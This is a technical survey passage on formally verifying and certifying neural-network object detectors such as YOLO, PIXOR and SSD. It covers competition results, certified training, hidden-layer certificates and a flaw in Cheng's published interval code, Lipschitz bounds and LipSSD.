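A verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons. Brückner and colleagues note that this works well when there are few inputs, and that splitting neurons suits larger numbers of inputs. Halving the range of each of the street image's 1,228,800 values would produce 2 to the power of 1,228,800 pieces. But a brightness change has a single parameter, and a verifier can easily cut its range into a thousand pieces. CCTSDB, a YOLO benchmark in the competition, has only two free inputs, and four tools settled all 39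 of its queries, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

The detector's design also affects the number of cases. Max pooling adds cases because any value in a pooling window might be the largest. Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, which is linear, and report that the detectors performed about as well. Their certificates hold for the modified detectors, so a manufacturer who wanted the same guarantees would have to deploy those.

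### How the tools perform on a small YOLO detector

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. Both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and work by Ladner and colleagues report results on a benchmark built from YOLOv2, an earlier YOLO model.

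The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, replaced YOLOv2's backbone with a much smaller network. The resulting network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, about 150 times fewer than the street image. It outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes, with 25 numbers per box for its position, confidence and class. The designers trained the network on attacked images and penalised the size of its weights, both of which tend to make verification easier.

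Each of the 72 queries tests whether, for every permitted version of an image under a bounded perturbation, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a preset threshold. The queries cover the network's raw output, not NMS. Their published description specifies no minimum overlap with the true box, so a proof rules out the object's disappearance but does not show that the box stays in the right place. In 2026 the time limits totalled six hours, an average of five minutes per query.

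| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 of 72 | 66 of 72 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 of 72 | 64 of 72 |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | 64 of 72 |
| PyRAT | 40 of 72 | 50 of 72 |
| SuperSimple | did not take part | 8 of 72 |

No tool found a counterexample in either year, so the six queries that α,β-CROWN left open in 2026 could be true or false. The higher numbers in 2026 do not necessarily mean that the tools improved. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor in 2026 but not in the earlier year. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, yet it went from 52 to 64 proofs. Unless one of those entries is out of date, the queries or the conditions were easier in 2026.

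SuperSimple's results give an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the statement. Its eight proofs against 66 suggest that linear relaxation alone is far too loose for most of these queries. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall in 2026.

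The table leaves out NNV, which reported 71 proofs in 2025, more than any other tool, and has no result for this benchmark in 2026. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its 71 answers may not all be proofs in the sense used here. Its 2025 results on a set of image classifiers support this doubt. NNV reported that 190 of 200 statements were true, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's 190 answers conflict with a counterexample.

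Verifiers can have bugs. To catch them, the competition includes SoundnessBench, whose queries have counterexamples that are hard to find. In 2025 all 50 of its statements were false, but CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all of them. No tool received a penalty on the YOLO benchmark, but that only means that nobody produced a counterexample to a claimed proof. There would be more reason to trust a certificate if a second, independently written verifier had reached the same result.

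### Keeping the shape of the perturbation set

Back-substitution keeps the relation between a neuron and the inputs, but it chooses the bounding lines for each ReLU using only that ReLU's input interval. In the toy detector, the reachable pairs of ReLU inputs form a diamond inside the box defined by their intervals. The lines must hold over the whole box, including an unreachable corner where the score would be 0.6. The score never drops below 0.8 over the diamond, so the constant 0.8 is a valid lower bound there. A verifier that used the diamond instead of the box could prove the exact result without splitting.

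The loss is especially large for Euclidean perturbations, where the set of allowed changes is a ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from its centre as the ball's surface is. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that avoids part of this loss. An affine layer turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. An earlier method from the same group, SDP-CROWN, enclosed it in an untilted ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in the directions where the true one is narrow. The new method keeps the tilt by describing the set as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the affine layer. This description is exact for the first layer, and in later layers the only errors are those carried over from earlier ones.

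Finding the best lines over such a set would normally require semidefinite programming, an optimisation over matrices that gives tight bounds but is too slow for large networks. Chiu and colleagues replace its main condition with a stricter one that can be checked by summing each row of a matrix. The bounds remain sound because the stricter condition implies the original. Chiu and colleagues also let the slopes vary freely, whereas SDP-CROWN took them from α-CROWN.

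The table shows the share of test images that each method certified on five image classifiers whose training did not limit their sensitivity to input changes. The "Limit" column gives the share that survived an attack, which no verifier can exceed.

| Dataset and network | Euclidean radius | Limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
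| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

On the second network, β-CROWN averaged 147 seconds per image, close to its 150-second limit, and certified 2.5% of the images. The affine-image method certified 90.5% in about four seconds per image without splitting. A better description of the set can evidently avoid the need to check a very large number of cases. The gains were much smaller on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN.

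These classifiers and perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean change of 32/255 spread evenly over them shifts each by little more than half a grey level. Chiu and colleagues did not test detectors, but they argue that Euclidean bounds are the natural way to measure changes in a network's hidden representations. If they are right, the method could become useful for certificates that start at a hidden layer.

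### Training a network to be easier to certify

Developers can also train the network so that simple bounds are enough to certify it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on the training images. Certified training computes the loss on the worst output that the propagated bounds allow. For a classifier, this means taking the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bounds of all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network has a certificate for that image. Training a detector can use the lower bound of an object's score in the same way, and researchers have trained the lidar detector PIXOR with a loss of this kind for perturbations at a hidden layer.

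Training with the full perturbation radius ε from the start usually fails, because an untrained network's intervals are so wide that the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make the output independent of the image. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training and gradually raise ε from 0 to its final value. Over the same period, they increase the weight of the worst-case loss from 0 to one half, and the loss on unaltered images receives the remaining weight.

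Suppose the toy detector's score is h₂ − wh₁, where this kind of training can adjust the weight w between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1 the interval lower bound is 0.8 − 0.2w, which rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as w falls from 1 to 0, while the true minimum is 0.8 throughout. Reducing w therefore makes the detector easier to certify but no more stable. It also reduces the influence of h₁, the only neuron that responds to a difference between the two inputs. If that difference helps to tell a cyclist from a lamp post, the detector becomes less accurate.

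Newer methods try to reduce this drop in accuracy. *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) uses an attack to find a harmful image inside the perturbation set, then propagates a much smaller box around that image. The small box constrains the weights less, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. Because the box leaves out most of the perturbation set, the training bounds prove nothing about the rest, and a verifier has to cover the full set after training, often with branch and bound. Another method, MTL-IBP, adds a loss on attacked images to the interval loss and adjusts their relative weights.

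Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and per-pixel radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
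| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good classifiers with ordinary training label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, the certified networks misclassify more than four in ten unaltered images. Few car manufacturers would accept such a large drop in accuracy in a detector, even for a guarantee on the remaining images. At 2/255 the drop is smaller, but the certificate covers a smaller set of perturbations.

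The verifier times out less often on networks trained at 8/255 than on those trained at 2/255. This matches the finding by Mao and colleagues that training at the larger radius gives tighter intervals. Timeouts also complicate comparisons between networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, 60.28% against 66.04%, but it may be just as robust and only harder to verify. If every input that timed out were robust, the figures would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrower one.

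### Differences between training seeds

Chance also affects how many images a verifier can certify. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026) measured the seed's effect in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. For each of two datasets, they trained ten small residual networks that differed only in their seeds. The datasets were MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and a set of images of the surface of Mars with and without frost. They stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

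The ten MNIST networks had almost identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of the images, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from about 2 to 10 points. None of the papers reported a confidence interval, and Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

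That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the papers they criticise train for certified robustness, which may well reduce the differences between seeds. The radius also matters, because the average certified share on MNIST falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so near 0.007 a small difference between two networks can change the result for many images. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, since an image that times out counts as uncertified. The finding is still a good reason to train several networks before claiming that one method is better than another.

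Picking the best of ten seeds can be unreliable. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, but for the Mars images it was as low as 0.311. A developer who chose a detector for its certificates on one set of street scenes might therefore see little of that advantage on another. Certificates already proved for a particular network remain valid regardless of the results from other seeds, but they do not apply to a retrained version, which may have far fewer certified images even if its accuracy is the same.

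## Guarantees for perturbations placed at a hidden layer

Interval bounds usually get looser with every layer they pass through, so one way to keep them tight is to start at a hidden layer. A verifier can take the features that a detector computes there for one scene, put a small interval around each, and propagate these intervals through only the remaining layers. The proof then covers every sensor input whose features fall within those starting intervals, whether the change came from a wet road, a dirty sensor cover or a deliberate attack.

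In the toy detector at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hidden values are h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the score is h₂ − h₁. If each hidden value can move by up to 0.1, the possible values form a box, and the score is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This bound is exact for the box because only one affine step remains. However, the box doesn't contain the hidden values of every input within 0.1 of the original. For example, raising x₁ to 1.1 and lowering x₂ to 0.9 moves h₁ to 0.2, outside the box. Determining how far a given change at the sensor can move the features requires a separate analysis of the backbone.

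Cheng, Huang and colleagues took this shortcut in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), using a network from the carmaker Audi that reads camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. They ignored the early layers and checked whether any allowed combination of features could lead to a dangerous output. This is sound if the allowed set contains every combination that can occur. But when they derived the set from all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, they always found counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture.

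Cheng and colleagues took the smallest and largest value of each feature on the training data and assumed that the features would stay within these ranges on the road. A monitor raises a warning if a feature leaves its range. Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved under this assumption that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on there. The proof also relies on a second trained network to recognise a right-hand bend.

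### The seven outputs of PIXOR

Cheng (2020) applies the idea to object detection in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, using a small box of features around each labelled scene instead of one large box around all the training data. The detector is *PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019), a single-stage lidar design that uses a top-down view of the points. Its grid covers an area of 70 by 80 metres with 175 by 200 cells, each 40 centimetres square. The head has four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 kernels and 96 channels, then an output layer that produces seven numbers per cell. PIXOR has no anchors, so these numbers describe a box directly.

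Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 1.6 metres wide and has a heading angle θ of 0. One cell it covers lies 0.8 metres from the car's centre in one direction and 0.2 metres in the other. The table shows the labels for this cell and the outputs that Cheng's method would accept if every tolerance δₖ were 0.01. Here dx and dy are the offsets to the car's centre and w and l are the car's width and length, all in metres. The logarithms are natural.

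| Output | Label | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | τ_s or more |
| cos θ | 1 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| sin θ | 0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| dx | 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| dy | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| log w | 0.470 | 0.460 to 0.480 (1.58 to 1.62 m) |
| log l | 1.386 | 1.376 to 1.396 (3.96 to 4.04 m) |

The tolerance δₖ is the largest error allowed in box output k, while the score only has to be on the correct side of its threshold. The metric values assume that the outputs are in their natural units. Yang and colleagues rescale the six box labels before training, each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, a tolerance of 0.01 is one hundredth of a standard deviation. Car widths vary little, so the limits on width would be much tighter than in the table.

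### The robust loss

Cheng freezes the backbone and trains the head. Each feature entering the head may increase or decrease by up to the feature radius ξ, which Cheng writes as Ξ. Propagating the resulting intervals through the head gives each output k a lower bound lₖ and an upper bound uₖ.

Freezing the earlier layers keeps ξ meaningful, because a radius is large or small only relative to the scale of the features. If training could change those layers, it could multiply all the features by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100. The detections would stay the same, but a perturbation of size ξ would have only a hundredth of its former effect.

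The robust loss measures how far the bounds extend beyond the accepted values. It needs a distance between a number v and an interval [a, b] that is zero whenever v lies inside:

dist(v, [a, b]) = max(a − v, v − b, 0).

Let yₖ be the label for box output k, and let Tₖ be the accepted interval from yₖ − δₖ to yₖ + δₖ. Apart from weighting factors, the robust loss for a cell with an object is

R = dist(l₀, [τ_s, 1]) + Σ (dist(lₖ, Tₖ) + dist(uₖ, Tₖ)),

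where l₀ is the lower bound on the score and the sum runs over the six box outputs. For an empty cell, the first term becomes dist(u₀, [0, τ_s]), because the danger there is a score that is too high.

The distance formula printed in Cheng's paper is not zero inside the tolerance interval. Taken literally, it would penalise outputs that are well within tolerance, and the loss would almost never reach zero. The paper's PyTorch version of the formula does return zero inside the interval, as the proof requires.

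Cheng also adds the box terms for empty cells, whereas Yang and colleagues compute the box loss only for cells on an object. The proof still holds with these terms, but because an empty cell has no true box, they make a zero loss harder to reach without making the detector any safer.

### Lemma 2 and its proof

Cheng's guarantee is Lemma 2 of the paper. Write hⱼ(x) for feature j of a labelled scene x, at the layer where the perturbation enters. Suppose that the robust loss R is zero at some cell of x, and that a new input x′ satisfies

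|hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(x)| ≤ ξ for every feature j.

If the cell contains an object in x, the detector's score for that cell on x′ is at least τ_s, and each box output differs from its label by at most δₖ. If the cell is empty in x, its score on x′ is at most τ_s.

The proof starts with the features of x′, which all lie within ξ of the features of x and are therefore inside the box from which the intervals started. Cheng assumes that the bounds are sound, meaning that the remaining layers map every point in that box to outputs between lₖ and uₖ. The seven outputs for x′ therefore lie between their bounds.

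The loss R is zero and is a sum of nonnegative terms, so each term must be zero. For a box output, lₖ and uₖ therefore lie inside Tₖ, as does every value between them, including the output for x′. For the score, the lower bound is at least τ_s if there is an object, and the upper bound is at most τ_s if there isn't.

Cheng also assumes that the bounds are exact when ξ = 0. Interval propagation satisfies this assumption because an interval of width zero stays a single number through every layer. At ξ = 0, the robust loss then depends only on the detector's ordinary output, and a zero loss means this output is within tolerance. The proof for positive ξ doesn't use the exactness assumption.

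A small positive loss still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Without weighting factors, a loss of R at a cell with an object guarantees a score of at least τ_s − R and box errors of at most δₖ + R. An average loss over many cells is less informative, because an average of 0.001 over 5,625 cells could come from a single cell with a loss of 5.6.

### Labelled scenes and unseen scenes

Lemma 2 applies to one labelled scene and one cell at a time. The scene need not come from the training set, so an engineer can compute R for a labelled validation scene and get the same guarantee wherever R is zero. The guarantee covers only the head's raw output. Cheng handles duplicate boxes separately by replacing NMS with non-max-inclusion.

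A scene met on the road has no label, so we cannot compute its robust loss. The guarantee covers it only if its features lie within ξ of those of a labelled scene with zero robust loss. The head has five layers with 3 by 3 kernels, so each cell's output depends on 11 by 11 positions with 96 features each, or 11,616 features. For a given cell, only these need to be within ξ, rather than all 3.36 million on the grid, but this is still a severe condition. If each feature independently had a 99.9% chance of being close enough, all 11,616 would be close enough about once in 110,000 cases. Real features are correlated, which should improve the odds, but zero loss on every training scene would still not show how many new scenes meet the condition.

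The detector could also compute intervals around the new scene's features. These would show whether the detector's output is stable, but not whether it is correct, because the new scene has no label to compare the output with.

Researchers use the same containment argument to speed up verification. Once a verifier has certified a property for a box at a hidden layer, the property also holds for every smaller box inside it. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) demonstrates this with a classifier for handwritten digits. The reason it gives, that the activations of similar images grow closer as they pass through the layers, might also help Lemma 2, but the activations don't necessarily come within 0.001 of each other.

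In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that the success of this reuse varies widely with the network, the dataset and the training method. A stored box that covers many different queries has to include all their unstable ReLUs, and too many of these make the bounds too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues built a tool that decides whether to store boxes and at which layers, but on average it was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach. Choosing ξ involves the same trade-off, since a larger radius covers more scenes but leaves fewer cells with zero loss.

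A monitor can only partly check the condition while the car is driving. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) computes bounds on the monitored neurons for each training input when the features at an earlier layer move by up to Δ. The monitor stores each neuron's smallest lower bound and largest upper bound over all the training data, and warns if a neuron leaves that range. A warning proves that no training input has all its features within Δ of the new ones, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that one does. In a laboratory test with a small vehicle, this method reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected about as many abnormal scenes, such as ice on the track.

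The monitor can raise no warning even when an input's features are more than Δ from those of every training input. Suppose two training inputs have the features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the monitor checks these features directly with Δ = 0.1. It accepts any value from −0.1 to 1.1 for each feature, so it raises no warning for (0, 1), which differs from each training input by a full unit in one feature. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that allows a certain number of neurons to fall outside their bounds, but Lemma 2 requires every neuron that affects the cell to stay within its bounds. Checking the lemma's condition properly requires comparing the new features with the stored features of each certified cell.

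### The trial on KITTI

Cheng tried the method on KITTI with an open-source version of PIXOR that Huang and Liu wrote for the University of Toronto's self-driving team (*Bird's Eye View Object Detection Algorithm for self-driving Cars*). The robust loss applied to a critical area of 30 by 30 metres, or 5,625 cells at PIXOR's usual resolution. The perturbation entered three layers before the output, so the intervals passed through two hidden convolutions and the output layer. The feature radius ξ was 0.001 and the tolerances δₖ were 0.01. For some models, the robust loss was zero without any robust training.

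If those zeros are correct, ordinary training was enough for these models at this radius. The trial then gives no evidence that robust training helps, because there was no loss to reduce.

The zero losses are also open to doubt, because a zero loss requires the unperturbed output to be within tolerance of the label already. In natural units, errors of 0.01 in the offsets and the two logarithms would give the parked car an IoU of about 0.98, ignoring its heading. The original PIXOR reached an average precision of 87.68% within 30 metres, but that measure counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.7.

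The intervals would also have to stay narrow. A neuron in any of the last three layers has 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights. If the absolute values of these weights add up to A for every neuron, interval propagation without ReLUs or normalisation multiplies the radius by A in each layer, so the output radius is 0.001 × A³. This is within a tolerance of 0.01 only if A is at most about 2.15. With PyTorch's default starting weights, A is about 14.7 and the output radius is about 3.2. Training changes the weights and ReLUs can narrow the intervals, so a zero loss is possible, but it would be surprising in a detector without robust training.

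### An error in the published code

The code in the paper's appendix contains an error that can produce false zeros. After the last hidden convolution, it passes the array of lower bounds and the array of upper bounds separately through the ordinary output layer, then treats the results as the lower and upper bounds on the output. This is correct only if none of the output layer's weights are negative. For example, a weight of −1 turns the interval [1, 2] into a "lower bound" of −1 and an "upper bound" of −2.

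Swapping results that come out in the wrong order is not enough. In these examples, each hidden value z lies in [1, 2].

| Output | Lower bound from the code | Upper bound from the code | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −z₁ | −1 | −2 | −2 to −1 |
| z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2z₁ − z₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |

In the second row, the code computes bounds that allow no change in the output. If the label were 0 and the tolerance 0.01, the code would report a loss of 0 for this output instead of 1.98. In the third row, the interval is only a third as wide as it should be, although it looks plausible.

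The published code in effect multiplies the radii by the weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. The centre-and-radius rule for affine layers fixes this by multiplying the radii by the absolute values of the weights. In PyTorch, the fix takes one call of the output layer on the centres and one convolution of the radii with the absolute weights and no bias term. The sigmoid can then be applied to both ends of the score interval.

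The code's comments also mention a ReLU after each of the two hidden convolutions, but the code doesn't apply one. If the detector has these ReLUs, the code computes bounds for a different network. For example, a hidden interval of [−2, −1] should become 0 before it reaches the next layer. If the detector doesn't have them, the last three layers are affine apart from the sigmoid, and merging them before taking absolute values would give exact ranges.

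For given hidden bounds, the output layer can reach both values that the code returns, so they always lie within the repaired bounds. The repair can therefore raise the loss but never lower it, and a loss of zero may become positive. If Cheng used this code for the trial, the reported zeros do not meet the soundness condition of Lemma 2 and certify nothing. The detectors may still be robust at ξ = 0.001. Recomputing the loss with the repaired code would show whether any of the zeros remain.

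The error leaves the method without a convincing test on a detector, but it doesn't affect Lemma 2 or show that robust training fails. *VerifIoU* (2024), a later study of an airport runway detector, still lists certified training for object detection as an open question.

A good test of the code draws random features from the box, runs them through the head and checks that every output lies between its bounds. In the second example above, almost any random draw would expose the faulty output layer. A check at ξ = 0 would miss it, because the lower and upper arrays are identical there and the ordinary layer gives the right answer for both. Other errors are harder to find, even in widely used tools. *SoundnessBench* (2024) revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou when it first appeared.

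## From a bound on hidden features to a bound on the sensor input

Even with correct code, Lemma 2 guarantees a detection only while the features stay within ξ of those of a labelled scene. A guarantee for the sensor needs one more statement:

|hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(x)| ≤ ξ for every feature j and every x′ in S(x).

Cheng assumes the inequality holds for each new input and never derives it from a limit on the input. The paper says the lemma characterises the allowed input change "implicitly yet mathematically". The set of safe inputs is well defined, but the lemma gives no way to tell how large it is. In the KITTI trial, the perturbation entered after the head's second convolution, so the missing bound has to cover the whole backbone and those two convolutions.

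### Bounding or measuring how far the features move

The most direct method propagates interval or linear bounds from the sensor's perturbation set through the backbone and sets ξ to the largest change possible in any feature. In the toy detector, changing both inputs by up to ε changes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 by up to 2ε each. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so each feature changes by at most 2ε. If h₁ and h₂ can each change by up to ξ, the score is at least 1 − 2ξ, which meets the threshold of 0.65 when ξ ≤ 0.175. Setting 2ε = 0.175 gives an input radius of 0.0875, half the true radius of 0.175.

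The loss comes from putting a box around the features, since no input reaches the box's worst corner. Tighter bounds on this backbone would not help, because each feature can move by the full 2ε. Linear relaxation from the inputs to the score certifies an ε of up to 0.117, and case splitting reaches the full 0.175. A verifier that can bound the backbone should therefore normally carry its bounds through to the output. Stopping to compute ξ makes sense mainly when an engineer wants to reuse one head certificate for several kinds of sensor change.

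Real backbones are much harder to bound than the toy one. In Cheng's trial, two head convolutions come before the perturbation. With PyTorch's default starting weights, each multiplies an interval's radius by about 14.7, ignoring ReLUs and normalisation. For the radius to stay within 0.001 after both, the features leaving the backbone could move by only 0.001/14.7², or about 0.0000046. The backbone's own layers would reduce the allowance further.

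Measuring ξ is far easier. An engineer can alter a scene thousands of times, record how far each feature moves and take the largest value, but this does not prove that no alteration could move a feature further. Consider a neuron with 864 weights of equal size, whose inputs each move independently and uniformly at random by up to ε. The standard deviation of its output is 1/√(3 × 864), or about a fiftieth, of the largest possible movement. Random tests would therefore almost never come close to the movement an attacker could cause by pushing every input in the harmful direction.

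### Lipschitz constants and the factor √n

A Lipschitz constant L gives a bound that holds for every scene. For Euclidean distances it means that

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

No single feature can change by more than the feature vector as a whole, so a Euclidean input change of at most ξ/L keeps every feature within ξ of its original value.

A radius that applies to each input value separately needs a conversion. If n values each change by up to ε, the Euclidean length of the change can reach ε√n. The guaranteed radius is therefore

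ε = ξ/(L√n).

The cropped PIXOR input in Cheng's trial has 300 × 300 × 36 = 3,240,000 values, so √n is 1,800. If the layers before the perturbation had a constant of 1, which is probably far less than ordinary training produces, ξ = 0.001 would guarantee an ε of only 0.001/1,800, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. One grey level in a camera image is about 7,000 times as large.

Removing the factor √n requires knowing more about the backbone. A feature that sums all the inputs, each weighted by 1/1,800, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and moves by exactly 1,800ε when every input rises by ε. If each feature depended only on a patch of 100 by 100 cells, n would be 360,000 and the guaranteed radius would triple to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

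Keeping the Euclidean ball at the hidden layer instead of replacing it with a box also helps. The first layer of the toy detector stretches every input change by √2 before the ReLUs, so the pair (h₁, h₂) moves at most √2 × √2ε = 2ε. The score falls by at most √2 times that distance, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2.83ε and certifies the detection up to an ε of 0.124, a larger ε than either the box or linear relaxation certifies. In Cheng's trial, each cell's output depends on 7 × 7 × 96 = 4,704 perturbed features. The corners of their box are about 69 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball inside it, so a head certificate for a ball would probably allow a much larger ξ.

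### Why products of layer constants are loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, so the usual substitute is the product of its layers' constants. In the Euclidean norm, an affine layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any change in its input. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of the largest singular values is an upper bound for the whole network (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

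The product is easy to compute, but it can be overly conservative, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). One reason is that two layers may stretch different directions. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together the layers leave the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer's constant is 10, so the product is 100.

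The product also leaves out the effect of the ReLUs. The function ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals |z| and has a constant of 1. Its two affine layers each have a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The bound has to be that large because it holds for any activation with a constant of 1, including the absolute value. With absolute values in place of the ReLUs, the function would be 2|z| and the product would be exact.

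A local constant, valid only near one input, can be much smaller. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses local estimates for ordinary classifiers, but they yield a certificate only when they are large enough. An estimate based on sampled slopes can be too low, because the steepest slope may lie between the samples.

### LipSSD

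Developers can avoid loose products by building every layer to have a constant of 1. In July 2026 Lébé and colleagues did this for most of the SSD detector and named the result LipSSD. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value would be enough for the bound, but the smaller singular values would then weaken the training gradients at every layer. LipSSD instead uses orthogonal convolutions, which keep all the singular values close to 1. For most layers, the method reshapes the kernel into a matrix M, scales it and repeats the step

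M ← 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM.

Each repetition moves the singular values closer to 1. A value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A final scaling factor ensures that the layer's constant is at most 1.

GroupSort replaces the ReLU. It sorts the values within small groups, so (3, −2) becomes (−2, 3) and keeps its length, whereas a ReLU would return (3, 0). One max-pooling layer keeps its overlapping 3 by 3 windows. Each of its inputs can affect nine outputs, so its constant is √9 = 3, which triples the bound for all later layers. A variant, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions to improve accuracy, but this makes the constant larger.

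The table gives mAP on clean images and under three white-box attacks with perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm. Two are designed to increase the detector's classification or box error, and the third, the vanishing attack, is designed to make it miss objects. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs in 20 classes, and LARD contains simulated views of airport runways. A box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5, even for cars.

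| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
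| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

LipSSD loses 22 points of clean mAP on Pascal VOC, but only 3 on KITTI and almost none on LARD. The scores under attack are harder to compare across datasets because the image sizes and attack budgets differ. Pascal VOC images are 300 by 300 pixels, and a budget of 3 spread evenly changes each pixel value by about 1.5 grey levels. KITTI and LARD images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a budget of 1 changes each value by about a seventh of a grey level. When the budget on KITTI rises to 3, the box attack reduces LipSSD's score to 48.9 and SSD's to 7.0.

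The temperature, a number in the training loss, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The loss multiplies the class scores by the temperature before comparing them with the label. At a high temperature, even a small lead for the right class gives a low loss. The detector can then fit more of the images, but an attack can easily overturn small leads. At a low temperature, the detector has to produce larger leads, and it gets fewer clean images right.

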